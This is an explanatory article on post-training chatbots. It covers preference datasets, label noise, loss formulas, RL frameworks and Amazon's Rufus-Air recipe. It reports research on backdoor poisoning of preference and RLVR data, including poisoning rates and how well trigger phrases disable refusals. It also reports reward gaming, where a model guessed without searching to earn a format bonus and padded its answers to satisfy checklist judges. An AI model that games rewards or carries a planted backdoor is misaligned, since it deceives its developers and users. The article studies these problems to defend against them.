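Amazon considered HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3 and Arena Human Preference for its RLHF stage. Arena Human Preference contains votes from a public website where visitors compare chatbots. The team dropped every pair with a missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answer, then scored the remaining answers with the Skywork reward model.

| | Arena Human Preference | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF |
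|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 84,402 | 38,459 | 112,052 |
| Pairs after filtering | 53,502 | 29,506 | 75,815 |
| Share removed | 37% | 23% | 32% |
| Average length of preferred answers (tokens) | 1,055 | 439 | 79 |
| Average length of rejected answers (tokens) | 624 | 373 | 73 |
| Average score of preferred answers | 17.06 | 9.60 | −4.23 |
| Average score of rejected answers | 12.08 | 2.95 | −8.41 |

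Even the most carefully made of the three lost almost a quarter of its pairs. The answers in HH-RLHF are only a few sentences long, which shows how much chatbots have changed. In the Arena data, the preferred answer is on average 69% longer than the rejected one, so a reward model trained on those pairs could learn to reward length for its own sake.

It is tempting to read the scores as a ranking, with Arena's answers the best and HH-RLHF's so bad that they fall below zero. But the scores do not work that way. Reward models like Skywork follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

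P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, so training never fixes where zero lies, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. Scores of 17 for an answer about carpets and −4 for one about careers therefore don't show which answer is better. The gap within a pair is meaningful because the unknown zero cancels out. The average gap is 5.0 for Arena, 6.7 for HelpSteer3 and 4.2 for HH-RLHF. HelpSteer3's larger gap makes sense, given that its makers had thrown out the disputed pairs.

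On paper HelpSteer3 looked like the best choice, but the training trials went against it. Chang and colleagues report three negative findings:

- Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made the model noticeably worse at other things, above all coding and following instructions, which is why the team introduced the filter.
- HelpSteer3's prompts are more varied, and Skywork could not score the answers to them reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
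- Prompts with complicated constraints, or ones that called for tools, were unsuitable for this stage, because the reward model could not tell whether an answer had met all the conditions.

So the Amazon team chose the filtered HH-RLHF prompts. HH-RLHF is the oldest of the datasets and has the shortest answers and the least checking, but Amazon needed only prompts simple enough for its reward model to evaluate. A team training a reward model from the labels would probably choose a different dataset. Wang and colleagues' reward models, trained on HelpSteer3, scored about ten percentage points higher than the best previous ones on two newer tests. Amazon's findings also come from only one base model and one reward model, and a better reward model might handle HelpSteer3's harder prompts.

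### Wrong and unstable labels

Another problem with HH-RLHF is unreliable labels, which Amazon avoided by ignoring the labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of them are unreliable, and finds considerable inconsistency in other public datasets, whether people or language models labelled them. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their crowdworkers in a similar share of cases, 37%.

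The estimated 39% of bad labels cannot all be random mistakes. If they were, even a reward model with perfect judgement would match only 61% of the labels. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) trained an ordinary reward model on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and it matched 73% of the labels it had not seen. Either the bad labels are concentrated in the helpfulness part, or many of them reflect a consistent preference that the estimation method counts as an error, such as a preference for answers with links, whether or not the links work. The second possibility is worse for anyone retraining a chatbot, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, while the chatbot learns a consistent preference.

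Some labels may not reflect a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets in which the same person had scored answers to several similar prompts. The typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts in PRISM, and on about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these differences must be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical. Still, if people's scores shift this much, a single choice between two answers is weak evidence of what they want.

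Several teams have proposed ways to clean preference data automatically. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 of these methods on four datasets, including HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. They cleaned each dataset with each method, trained Llama 3 8B on the result, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The same method scored highest on all four datasets. It removes a pair if most of six public reward models score the rejected answer above the preferred one. On HH-RLHF, this raised the average score from 6.0 to 7.3.

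Swapping the disputed labels instead of removing the pairs helped on HH-RLHF, but on the other three datasets it left the chatbot worse than no cleaning did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the score fell from 6.3 to 3.2. A single language model as judge did less well than the committee. Cleaning was also riskier where the original labels were good. On HelpSteer2, where several annotators labeled each pair, eight of the 13 methods lowered the score. Using reward models to choose the data and another reward model to grade the outcome is somewhat circular, though GPT-4o, acting as a second judge, also rated the committee's method well.

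### Why public tasks are scarce

RLVR avoids these disputes because a program decides whether the answer is right, but it needs tasks, which are in short supply. Hall attributes the shortage to post-training's need for tasks rather than the documents used in pretraining. People seldom leave tasks behind in a form that a machine can attempt again. For example, someone booking a trip may change their mind along the way, and by the next day the same seats and prices are no longer available.

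A reusable task has to preserve an environment to act in, tools for acting in it, a statement of what the user wants and a way to grade the outcome. People in most fields don't keep all of this, but programmers routinely save bug reports, tests and old versions of their code as part of their normal work.

Even in software the yield is low, as Hall shows with SWE-bench, a set of real bugs for models to fix. Its creators started with just over 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from 12 Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that the project had accepted, that addressed a reported issue and that altered a test. About 80% of those then proved unusable, often because nobody could rebuild the program as it had been at the time, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later paid 93 experienced developers to review 1,699 of them, and the reviewers flagged more than two thirds for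 vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious faults. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit concluded that about a sixth of those were broken. If the reviewed sample was typical, the 90,000 pull requests yielded fewer than 800 sound tasks.

Hall concludes that making tasks out of software looks "less like curation and more like manufacturing". For Rufus-Air, Amazon found enough public material for three stages of training with tools, but people had manufactured that material. One of the SFT datasets, for example, consists of conversations that a Qwen3 model produced in a simulated environment, and others started from pull requests, much as SWE-bench did. Manufacturing tasks works best where a computer can restore the starting point and check the result. Retrainers in medicine or law can find plenty of text in their fields, but nothing like a software project's test suite for checking whether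 the model handled a case correctly.

### Poisoned data

Unlike the accidental faults described so far, data poisoning is deliberate. Someone plants records that teach a model something its developers do not want. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a prompt contains a secret phrase. Anyone can contribute to some public datasets, and people who retrain models seldom read everything they download.

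Earlier attacks on language models had narrow aims, such as making a model write negatively about one chosen target. Rando and Tramèr used RLHF to plant a universal backdoor, a phrase that would switch off the chatbot's refusals on any subject. They supposed that one of the annotators who built HH-RLHF was dishonest. Mislabelling 0.5% of the harmlessness data, about 200 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the phrase was present, the model picked the safer of two answers 44% of the time, down from 75%. With 4% of the data poisoned, it did so about 30% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so the usual tests would not have detected the backdoor.

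Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data. Rando and Tramèr attribute this to the two steps of RLHF. The annotator can influence the reward model but does not write the answers that the chatbot generates during reinforcement learning. Less poisoned data was enough if the training ran longer or the backdoor covered only one subject.

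How easily one person could supply 5% of a dataset depends on how it was made. Twenty people produced 80% of HH-RLHF, an average of 4% each. In HelpSteer3, a dishonest annotator would have been one of 6,400, and at least two other people would have judged the same pair.

Later studies needed less poisoned data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high success from poisoning 2% of the preference data for models that handle images as well as text. RLVR is also vulnerable, even though its checking programs are hard to fool. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks, about 2% of the training set, without changing the checker. When the hidden trigger was present, a model with 3 billion parameters gave harmful answers in 74% of cases instead of 12%. Without the trigger, the model was about as safe as before and did just as well in mathematics.

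The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their percentage. Guo and colleagues found that 200 tasks were enough whether the clean data contained 8,000 examples or 13,000. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the same pattern in pretraining. About 250 poisoned documents compromised every model tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Smaller experiments with fine-tuning gave a similar result. If this holds for post-training in general, adding clean data does not weaken the attack, even in a mix of nine million examples, where 250 poisoned ones would make up less than 0.003%.

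Theoretical results seem to conflict with this. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite an earlier proof that the amount of added poison must grow in step with the dataset. Their own analysis covers swapped labels in a simplified form of DPO. It shows that the number of swaps must also grow with how far the attacker wants to move the model, and gives conditions under which no attack of a given size can succeed. The findings probably differ because the attackers have different goals. An attacker who wants to change a chatbot's general behaviour has to outweigh all the honest data about that behaviour, but a backdoor depends on a phrase that never appears in the honest data, so the attacker has no competing examples to outweigh.

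Using a bigger model is not a reliable defence either. Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In *DPOison-VL*, the smaller of two Qwen models was easier to poison for one purpose and the larger for another. Guo and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model did somewhat better than their 3-billion-parameter one, but it still gave harmful answers in 64% of cases when the trigger was present. All of these models are small by current standards.

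Later training on clean data can disable or weaken an attack. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a round of DPO on clean harmlessness data disabled a backdoor that the researchers had planted during SFT. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), clean mathematics data weakened an attack on a small reasoning model, but the attack still worked more than half the time and the model became worse at reasoning. One plausible reason for the difference is that the harmlessness data covered the targeted behaviour and the mathematics data did not. Poison in the DPO data itself may also have only a partial effect. When 10% of the HH-RLHF pairs were poisoned, the models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) learned to prefer the planted answers but did not write them as readily. One model's helpfulness score rose by 18 points, so anyone judging by that score would have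 thought the training had worked.

No single check covers all of these problems. Having several people judge each pair limits any one person's influence, and a record of who contributed what lets a developer remove one person's work. A retrainer can train small models with and without a doubtful source and compare them, or finish training on preference data whose origin is certain. Methods like Goodfire's can trace a behaviour back to training examples, but only after somebody has noticed the behaviour.

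### Traits inherited from a teacher model

Datasets written by models can also pass on the teacher model's traits without anyone intending it. A student trained on a flattering teacher's answers learns to flatter. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass to a student even when the data does not appear to contain it, which they called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and train a second copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats far more often than it did before the training.

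This seems to happen because the instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher generates. A student that began as the same model can most easily reproduce those digits by shifting its internal activity in the same direction, which also gives it a preference for cats. Neither a person reading the numbers nor a filter for the word "cat" would find anything wrong.

How much this matters in practice depends on how the student model is trained and prompted, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which tested small open-weight models. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full training because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect appeared with medium-sized add-ons, faded with very small or very large ones, and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt,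 the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when tested without one. Its normal rate was 9%. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of one training method.

There is little doubt that the effect is real. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original result for Qwen2.5-7B, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds the effect in eight more kinds of training task. The second study also used LoRA, so it does not contradict Nief and colleagues.

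Whether a trait can pass between different models is less settled. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass a preference for cats, dogs or tigers from OLMo to Qwen, but Qwen named each animal less often after training than before. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found some transfer of preferences for trees and colours between different models, but it used small models such as Pythia-160M, and a few of the preferences did not transfer reliably in every setting.

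Hidden transfer therefore looks unlikely for a project like Rufus-Air, because its base model comes from the GLM family, while most of the answers came from DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS models. Small retrainers run a greater risk, because they often train a Qwen model cheaply with LoRA, and several of the public datasets in Amazon's list consist of answers by Qwen models. This combination is close to the laboratory conditions, though a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than, say, a willingness to deceive.

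Retrainers can avoid most of the problem by choosing data from a different model family than the one they train, provided the dataset's makers recorded which model wrote what. Those who cannot may be able to filter the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method that identifies and blocks the hidden trait without harming the student's performance on the task. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared once training skipped the tokens where teacher and student would have chosen differently. Testing the finished model also helps, but only under the right conditions, since a test of the wolf-loving student without its usual system prompt would have found almost no sign of the trait.

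## The training code, from preference data to a chatbot

Most of the code in a post-training release supports one operation, repeated thousands of times. The code calculates a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly at the current stage's task, then works out how each weight affects the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. SFT, reward modelling, DPO and reinforcement learning differ mainly in how they define the loss. The loss formulas are short enough to work through by hand, and several common failures follow directly from them.

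### Imitating example answers

In SFT, the loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the example answer:

SFT loss = −(1/N) × Σ mₜ × log p(token t | everything before it)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and Σ sums over every token in the conversation. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's answer and 0 for all others, and N is the number of tokens with a mask of 1. The user's question remains as context, but the model isn't trained to write it. Tool output also has a mask of 0, because a model trained to write search results might make them up instead of searching. Of the 44.5 billion tokens in Rufus-Air's SFT data, 27 billion counted towards the loss.

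A falling loss does not guarantee a better chatbot. During Rufus-Air's SFT, the loss fell from 0.84 to about 0.34, so the typical probability of the right token rose from 43% to 71%. But Chang and colleagues found that test scores levelled off during the first of three passes through the data. The loss then dropped each time the data began to repeat, as usually happens when a model trains on examples it has already seen. The team continued with a checkpoint from roughly halfway through the run.

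### Turning preferences into scores

The reward model learns from preference pairs. For each pair, its loss is

reward-model loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r is the score of an answer and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula from the comparison of datasets, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Suppose the reward model gives 3 to the advice to blot the wine stain and 1 to the advice to pour bleach on it. The gap is 2, so the model puts the probability that people prefer blotting at σ(2), or about 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If both answers had the same score, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

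If a careless annotator labelled the bleach answer as better, the gap would become −2, the probability 0.12 and the loss 2.13. A pair's influence on the scores depends on one minus the probability, which is 0.88 for this pair and 0.12 for the correctly labelled one. This weighting helps when the reward model is wrong and the label is right, but it also gives a wrong label about seven times the influence of a correct pair that the model already scores well.

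### The RLHF objective and the DPO shortcut

RLHF trains the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from the model it started as. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give the standard form of this goal, which training tries to make as large as possible:

RLHF objective = average reward − β × KL(chatbot ‖ starting model)

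KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, usually the SFT checkpoint. For a single answer, the code can estimate it as the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become. If an answer is now 100 times as likely, the estimate is log 100, or 4.6. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.46, so the answer has to score about half a point higher to offset it. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those it learned from. If β is too high, the chatbot hardly changes, and if it is too low, training can push the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

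With PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, this takes up to four models at once. There is the chatbot, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward a half-finished answer will earn. DPO, which appeared in 2023, needs only the first two. It relies on a mathematical fact about the RLHF objective. For any fixed reward model, the best possible chatbot gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, the reward of an answer must equal β × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss for the chatbot itself:

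DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_new(chosen) / p_start(chosen)) − log(p_new(rejected) / p_start(rejected))])

At the start of training, the model hasn't changed, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer becomes ten times as likely and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, the bracket rises to 4.6 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49.

DPO needs two fewer models than PPO and, more importantly, doesn't generate new answers during training, so a run is almost as simple as SFT. But the chatbot learns only from answers already in the dataset, many of which other models wrote. If it develops a bad habit that appears in none of the pairs, the loss doesn't correct it. The loss also depends only on how the preferred answer's likelihood changes relative to the rejected one's, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls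 faster.

Amazon's team chose reinforcement learning over DPO for the last stage of Rufus-Air so that the reward would act on the model's own answers. Lambert and colleagues kept DPO for Tülu 3 but partly achieved the same goal by including answers from their own SFT checkpoint in the preference data. In the largest Tülu 3 model, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a comparison of chat answers, from 30.4 to 49.8, but lowered the score on a mathematics test from 63.4 to 59.9. The RLVR stage that followed raised the mathematics score to 67.3.

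### Comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, keeps the generation step but drops the value model. The chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the baseline. Each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the chatbot writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.5 = −0.5. If the first answer had earned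 a reward of only 0.1, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference.

| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.75 and −0.25 |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.075 and −0.025 |

This does no harm when a program awards either 1 or 0 and is always right. But Rufus-Air's search stage used a language model as judge, which could award partial credit and sometimes gave the same answer different scores. If only one answer in a group of 16 scores above zero, it gets an advantage of 3.75 whatever its score, about 3.9 times what a success gets when half the group succeeds. A stray 0.1 could therefore count for as much as a real solution. Groups with a single success were common because the team had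 deliberately kept questions that the model solved as rarely as one time in eight.

Chang and colleagues therefore subtracted the average but left out the division, following a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO. In two runs that differed only in this setting, the run without the division scored higher at every matched evaluation on held-out questions. Its scores ranged from 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it. This is only one pair of runs with one judge, but the lead was consistent and the arithmetic explains it.

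Under this formula, if every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Among the questions Amazon considered for the search stage, the model never solved 15.5% and always solved 31.4%, so nearly half would have taught it nothing. Training recipes therefore filter out many prompts that are too easy or too hard. In the reasoning stage, Amazon's team drew 1,024 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 256.

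GRPO also borrows a safety limit from PPO, because the trainer often makes several updates from one batch of answers. For each token, the code divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the token. This ratio, ρ, starts at 1, and training maximises

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token in a good answer can rise from a probability of 0.20 to 0.24 before the formula stops rewarding further increases. A token that starts at 0.01 can only reach 0.012, so unusual wordings have little room to grow and the chatbot's answers may become monotonous. A popular change called clip-higher raises the upper limit alone. Another, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), calculates one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token, which Amazon's team found more stable for long answers.

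### The software that runs the loop

Reinforcement learning needs three programs that work in turn. A generation engine, usually vLLM or SGLang, runs the current chatbot to write answers. A scorer, which may be a reward model, a checking program or a language model acting as judge, gives each answer a reward. The trainer then updates the chatbot's weights and sends them to the generation engine. In each round of Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, the engine wrote 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, and the trainer made two updates from the 4,096 results.

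In the simplest arrangement, each program waits for the one before it to finish, so a few very long answers can leave expensive hardware idle. In an asynchronous arrangement, the engine generates answers continuously and the trainer processes them from a queue. This uses the hardware better, but the answers come from a slightly outdated version of the chatbot. Hugging Face's training library, TRL, still mainly used the simple loop when version 1.0 came out in March 2026, according to the announcement, *TRL v1.0* (2026).

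Frameworks such as TRL provide the training loop, so retrainers do not have to write it. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) traced the code of seven such frameworks up to October 2026 and identified 13 recent reinforcement learning methods, among them clip-higher and GSPO, that at least three of the frameworks include. The table combines these results with a comparison in Hugging Face's announcement and with *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the documentation for Ai2's own code. RLOO and REINFORCE++ are related to GRPO and, like it, do not use a value model.

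| Framework | Main training methods | Of the 13 recent methods | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL (Hugging Face) | SFT, reward models, DPO and variants, GRPO, RLOO, distillation | 10 | One GPU upwards, with little setup |
| OpenRLHF (no company behind it) | SFT, DPO, PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ | 8 | Several GPUs or machines |
| verl (ByteDance) | SFT, distillation, PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++, but not DPO | 13 | Large clusters, with runs of up to 671 billion parameters |
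| slime (the group behind the GLM models) | SFT, PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ | 9 | Clusters and very large models |
| open-instruct (Ai2) | SFT, DPO, GRPO | Not counted | Repeating or adapting Tülu and Olmo |

A retrainer who has preference pairs and one GPU would probably choose TRL, which gets 3 million downloads a month, according to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own comparison rates verl and OpenRLHF above TRL for large-scale training. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that verl processed 2.0 to 2.5 times as many tokens per second on each GPU as TRL in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. Those tests predate TRL 1.0. A release after 1.0, described in Hugging Face's *TRL*, moved the distillation trainer from experimental to stable.

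The largest projects don't use TRL, the most popular framework. Pan read 13 technical reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, and none mentioned TRL. One model was trained with slime, and most of the others with private systems. Amazon built Rufus-Air on its own adaptation of slime.

Frameworks also determine which research a retrainer can easily use. Pan found that of 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models, only 37 had their methods added to any of the seven frameworks. TRL added GSPO three days after its publication. For nearly all the other methods, a retrainer would have to find the researchers' code or implement the method from the paper.

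### Why a repeated run comes out differently

Even a careful repeat of the training will not match the original exactly, because the chatbot picks its words partly at random. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three almost identical reinforcement learning runs. Their scores differed by about 1.6 points on tasks similar to the training data and 2.0 points on others, and most of the variation on individual tests came from the testing. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two runs with different random seeds scored within 2.1 points of each other on every test except one, where they differed by 4.0 points. A ten-point gap between a retrained copy and the original is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

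*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports that TRL offers five incompatible versions of GRPO in one configuration file, so two papers that both report training "with GRPO" may not be comparable. One difference between the versions is how they average over long answers. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. If the code first averages over the tokens in each answer, each token's share is −0.005 in a 100-token answer but only −0.0005 in a 1,000-token answer. Each token in a long wrong answer is therefore penalized less, and the chatbot's wrong answers tend to get longer. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch removes this effect. TRL made that its default in August 2025, so the same training script can give different results before and after the update.

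That fix does not suit every run. In Rufus-Air's search stage, where attempts reached 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, the team kept averaging within each answer because the longest attempts would otherwise have dominated training.

Frameworks also use different names for settings with the same effect. The upper limit for clip-higher is clip_ratio_high in verl, epsilon_high in TRL and eps_clip_low_high in OpenRLHF. Someone moving a recipe between frameworks has to translate every setting, and any they miss takes the new framework's default without warning.

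Few people write such details down. Verma (2026) complains in *What Broke & Why* that the papers on these algorithms describe experiments on much larger models and clusters, "with the failures edited out". The book covers runs on one or a few GPUs. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and in one comparison, the ranking changed when the test grew from 36 questions to 500. Users also rarely report failed runs in public. Pan found only 48 such reports among 7,075 discussions of the seven frameworks, and 23 of those described a collapse without naming a cause.

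**Chat templates.** A model receives a conversation as one long string, in which a chat template marks where each speaker begins and ends. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a missing newline or an extra space can make a model significantly worse once it is in use. Templates can also change earlier parts of a conversation. Some Qwen models put their reasoning between special markers, and *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that Qwen's template can delete an earlier marker when the conversation continues. Masters and colleagues describe a case in which the training side of verl inserted empty reasoning sections that were absent during generation. This shifted the mask by tens of tokens, so it no longer lined up with the right part of the conversation. Six users reproduced the problem.

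**Re-tokenised text.** The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A chatbot might write "carpet" as "car" followed by "pet", although the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would normally use a single token. If the software stores the answer as text and splits it again for training, the trainer adjusts the probability of a token the chatbot never chose. This happens easily with chatbots that use tools, because the software must convert their output to text to carry out each request. *AT²PO* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with both methods and traced the text version's instability mainly to this problem.

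The solution is to save the original tokens and pass them straight to the trainer. Rufus-Air's software does this, as does Miles, an offshoot of slime. *Miles v0.1* (2026) reports that the Miles server also stores the probability of each token and overrides any token data supplied by the chatbot's surrounding program. Laguna's developers found that training on saved tokens carries a risk, because the template may be slightly different when the model is later used. Their software therefore checks after each generation step that the template reproduces the saved text exactly.

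Even with identical tokens and weights, the generation engine and the trainer can calculate different probabilities, because they are different programs and often use different numerical precision. Rufus-Air generated answers mostly with 8-bit numbers, for speed, and trained with 16-bit ones. If the engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.40, the ratio ρ is 0.8 before any learning has happened, so the trainer calculates the update as if the model had already changed.

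The disagreement is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can send the token to different sub-networks. One fix is to record which sub-networks the engine chose and make the trainer use the same ones. Another is to limit how much weight a mismatched token can have. Pan found that this mismatch was the most common stated cause of failure, given in 12 of the 25 reports that included a cause. Updating the engine can be enough to cause it. Masters and colleagues cite an OpenRLHF user whose reward curves diverged between versions 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 of vLLM, with the same random seed.

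If a tool times out, the software needs a rule for what reward to give the attempt. Masters and colleagues found that one popular library, Verifiers, gives a reward of 0 when the scoring code itself breaks down. In a group with one success, two failures and one such breakdown, counting the breakdown as a result lowers the average reward from 0.33 to 0.25 and pushes the chatbot away from an attempt that may have been good. In its coding-agent stage, Amazon's team labelled such attempts as aborted and removed them before calculating the advantages.

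### Gaming the reward, and the order of the stages

A run can be free of all these faults and still produce a bad chatbot, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the reward. In Rufus-Air's search stage, the model at first earned a small bonus for putting its answer in the required format, and it learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. The team removed the bonus and gave positive rewards only after at least two successful tool calls. A model can still answer from memory after two pointless searches, so the team also reads sample transcripts.

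Using judges with checklists can cause a similar problem. In the instruction-following stage, the team tried checklists that also rewarded useful but optional content, with about ten items per prompt. The model began to write long, repetitive answers that touched on as many items as possible. When the checklist contained only what the prompt required, the model's responses shrank during training from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600.

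For the final RLHF stage, the team discouraged long answers by subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's score, but only if the score was positive. This rule is odd for a Bradley–Terry model because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. The zero point normally has no effect in GRPO, which subtracts the group average, but here it determines which answers are penalized. The penalty applies to an overlong answer that scores 1 but not to one that scores −1, even if the two are equally good answers to different prompts. Someone who repeats the stage with another reward model could therefore get longer or shorter answers just because that model has a different zero point.

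Developers often retrain the reward model on the chatbot's latest answers, hoping that new comparisons will correct its errors. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can backfire. If training has pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model overrates, those answers dominate the new data too. A reward model that is too simple to represent what people want may then repeat its mistake with more confidence. The researchers propose an extra penalty on answers that would shift the reward model in the chatbot's favour. This prevented the failure in simulations and in a chatbot with about 1 billion parameters. Their proof assumes that the reward model has a single best set of weights, which large neural networks generally do not have, so the evidence that the penalty would work in larger chatbots comes from small experiments.

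Rufus-Air's recipe leaves RLHF until last because of this danger. The instruction-following stage comes fairly early, even though a language model judges part of it. Chang and colleagues argue that following instructions is close to what the model already does, so it has little room to exploit the judge, and they saw no serious cases.

A stage of 29 rounds gives the model the same time to exploit the reward whether it comes early or late, so the team's argument that a late stage gives it less time does not hold if taken literally. A better argument is that a bad habit learned early would become the starting point for every later stage. But one could also argue for putting the stages with reliable rewards last, so that they repair the damage. The team did not compare the two orders. It describes its own as one that worked, shaped partly by earlier experiments and the computing budget.

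There is better evidence for putting the reasoning stage before the instruction-following stage, which improved the model more when it started from the reasoning checkpoint than when it started directly from SFT, especially on complicated instructions. No order can protect earlier gains, because every stage changes the same weights. The coding-agent stage raised Rufus-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified from 65.6 to 67.8, but after the next two stages the score was back at 65.6. Anyone who adds a stage therefore has to retest the old skills as well as test the new one.

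## Retraining on one's own data, with costs

An organisation that wants its own chatbot can usually keep the released training code and change only the data. For example, a clinic might want a chatbot that drafts replies to patients' messages about appointments, medicines and aftercare for its nurses to check. It could mix 5,000 past dialogues between nurses and patients with 95,000 examples from a public release. The computing for a project of this size is cheap. Most of the effort goes into preparing the dialogues and deciding what makes one reply better than another.

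### Choosing a starting point

The clinic can start from any checkpoint in a release such as Ai2's Tülu 3. The main choice is between a base model, an SFT checkpoint and a finished chatbot.

| Starting point | What it keeps | What the retrainer has to add | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Language and general knowledge, but no chatbot habits | All of post-training, including safety training | Teams with a lot of data, or a language that existing chatbots handle badly |
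| SFT checkpoint | The chat format and a broad ability to follow instructions | Preference training and reinforcement learning | Teams with their own standards for a good answer |
| Finished chatbot | All earlier training, including the developer's preferences | Only the new field | Small budgets and changes of tone or format |

An SFT checkpoint can already be a capable chatbot. Before any reinforcement learning, Rufus-Air scored 57.8 on IFBench, compared with 33.6 for the official chatbot built on the same base model. It was also ahead in competition mathematics but trailed on graduate-level science questions, by 68.2 to 73.9. It was weak in long conversations. Chang and colleagues report that after two stages of reinforcement learning, it scored 31.1 on Multi-challenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of instructions over several turns. The instruction-following stage then raised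 the score to 55.8. A clinic that starts from an SFT checkpoint and skips the later stages may therefore get a chatbot that answers single questions well but forgets, when a patient asks about antibiotics in the fourth message, the allergy they mentioned in the first.

A finished chatbot has already been through the training stages after SFT, but new SFT can undo some of their effects. The chatbot also has less to gain from further training. Lambert and colleagues found that RLVR improved Tülu 3 more when applied to the SFT checkpoint than when applied after DPO, although the best final models had been through DPO first.

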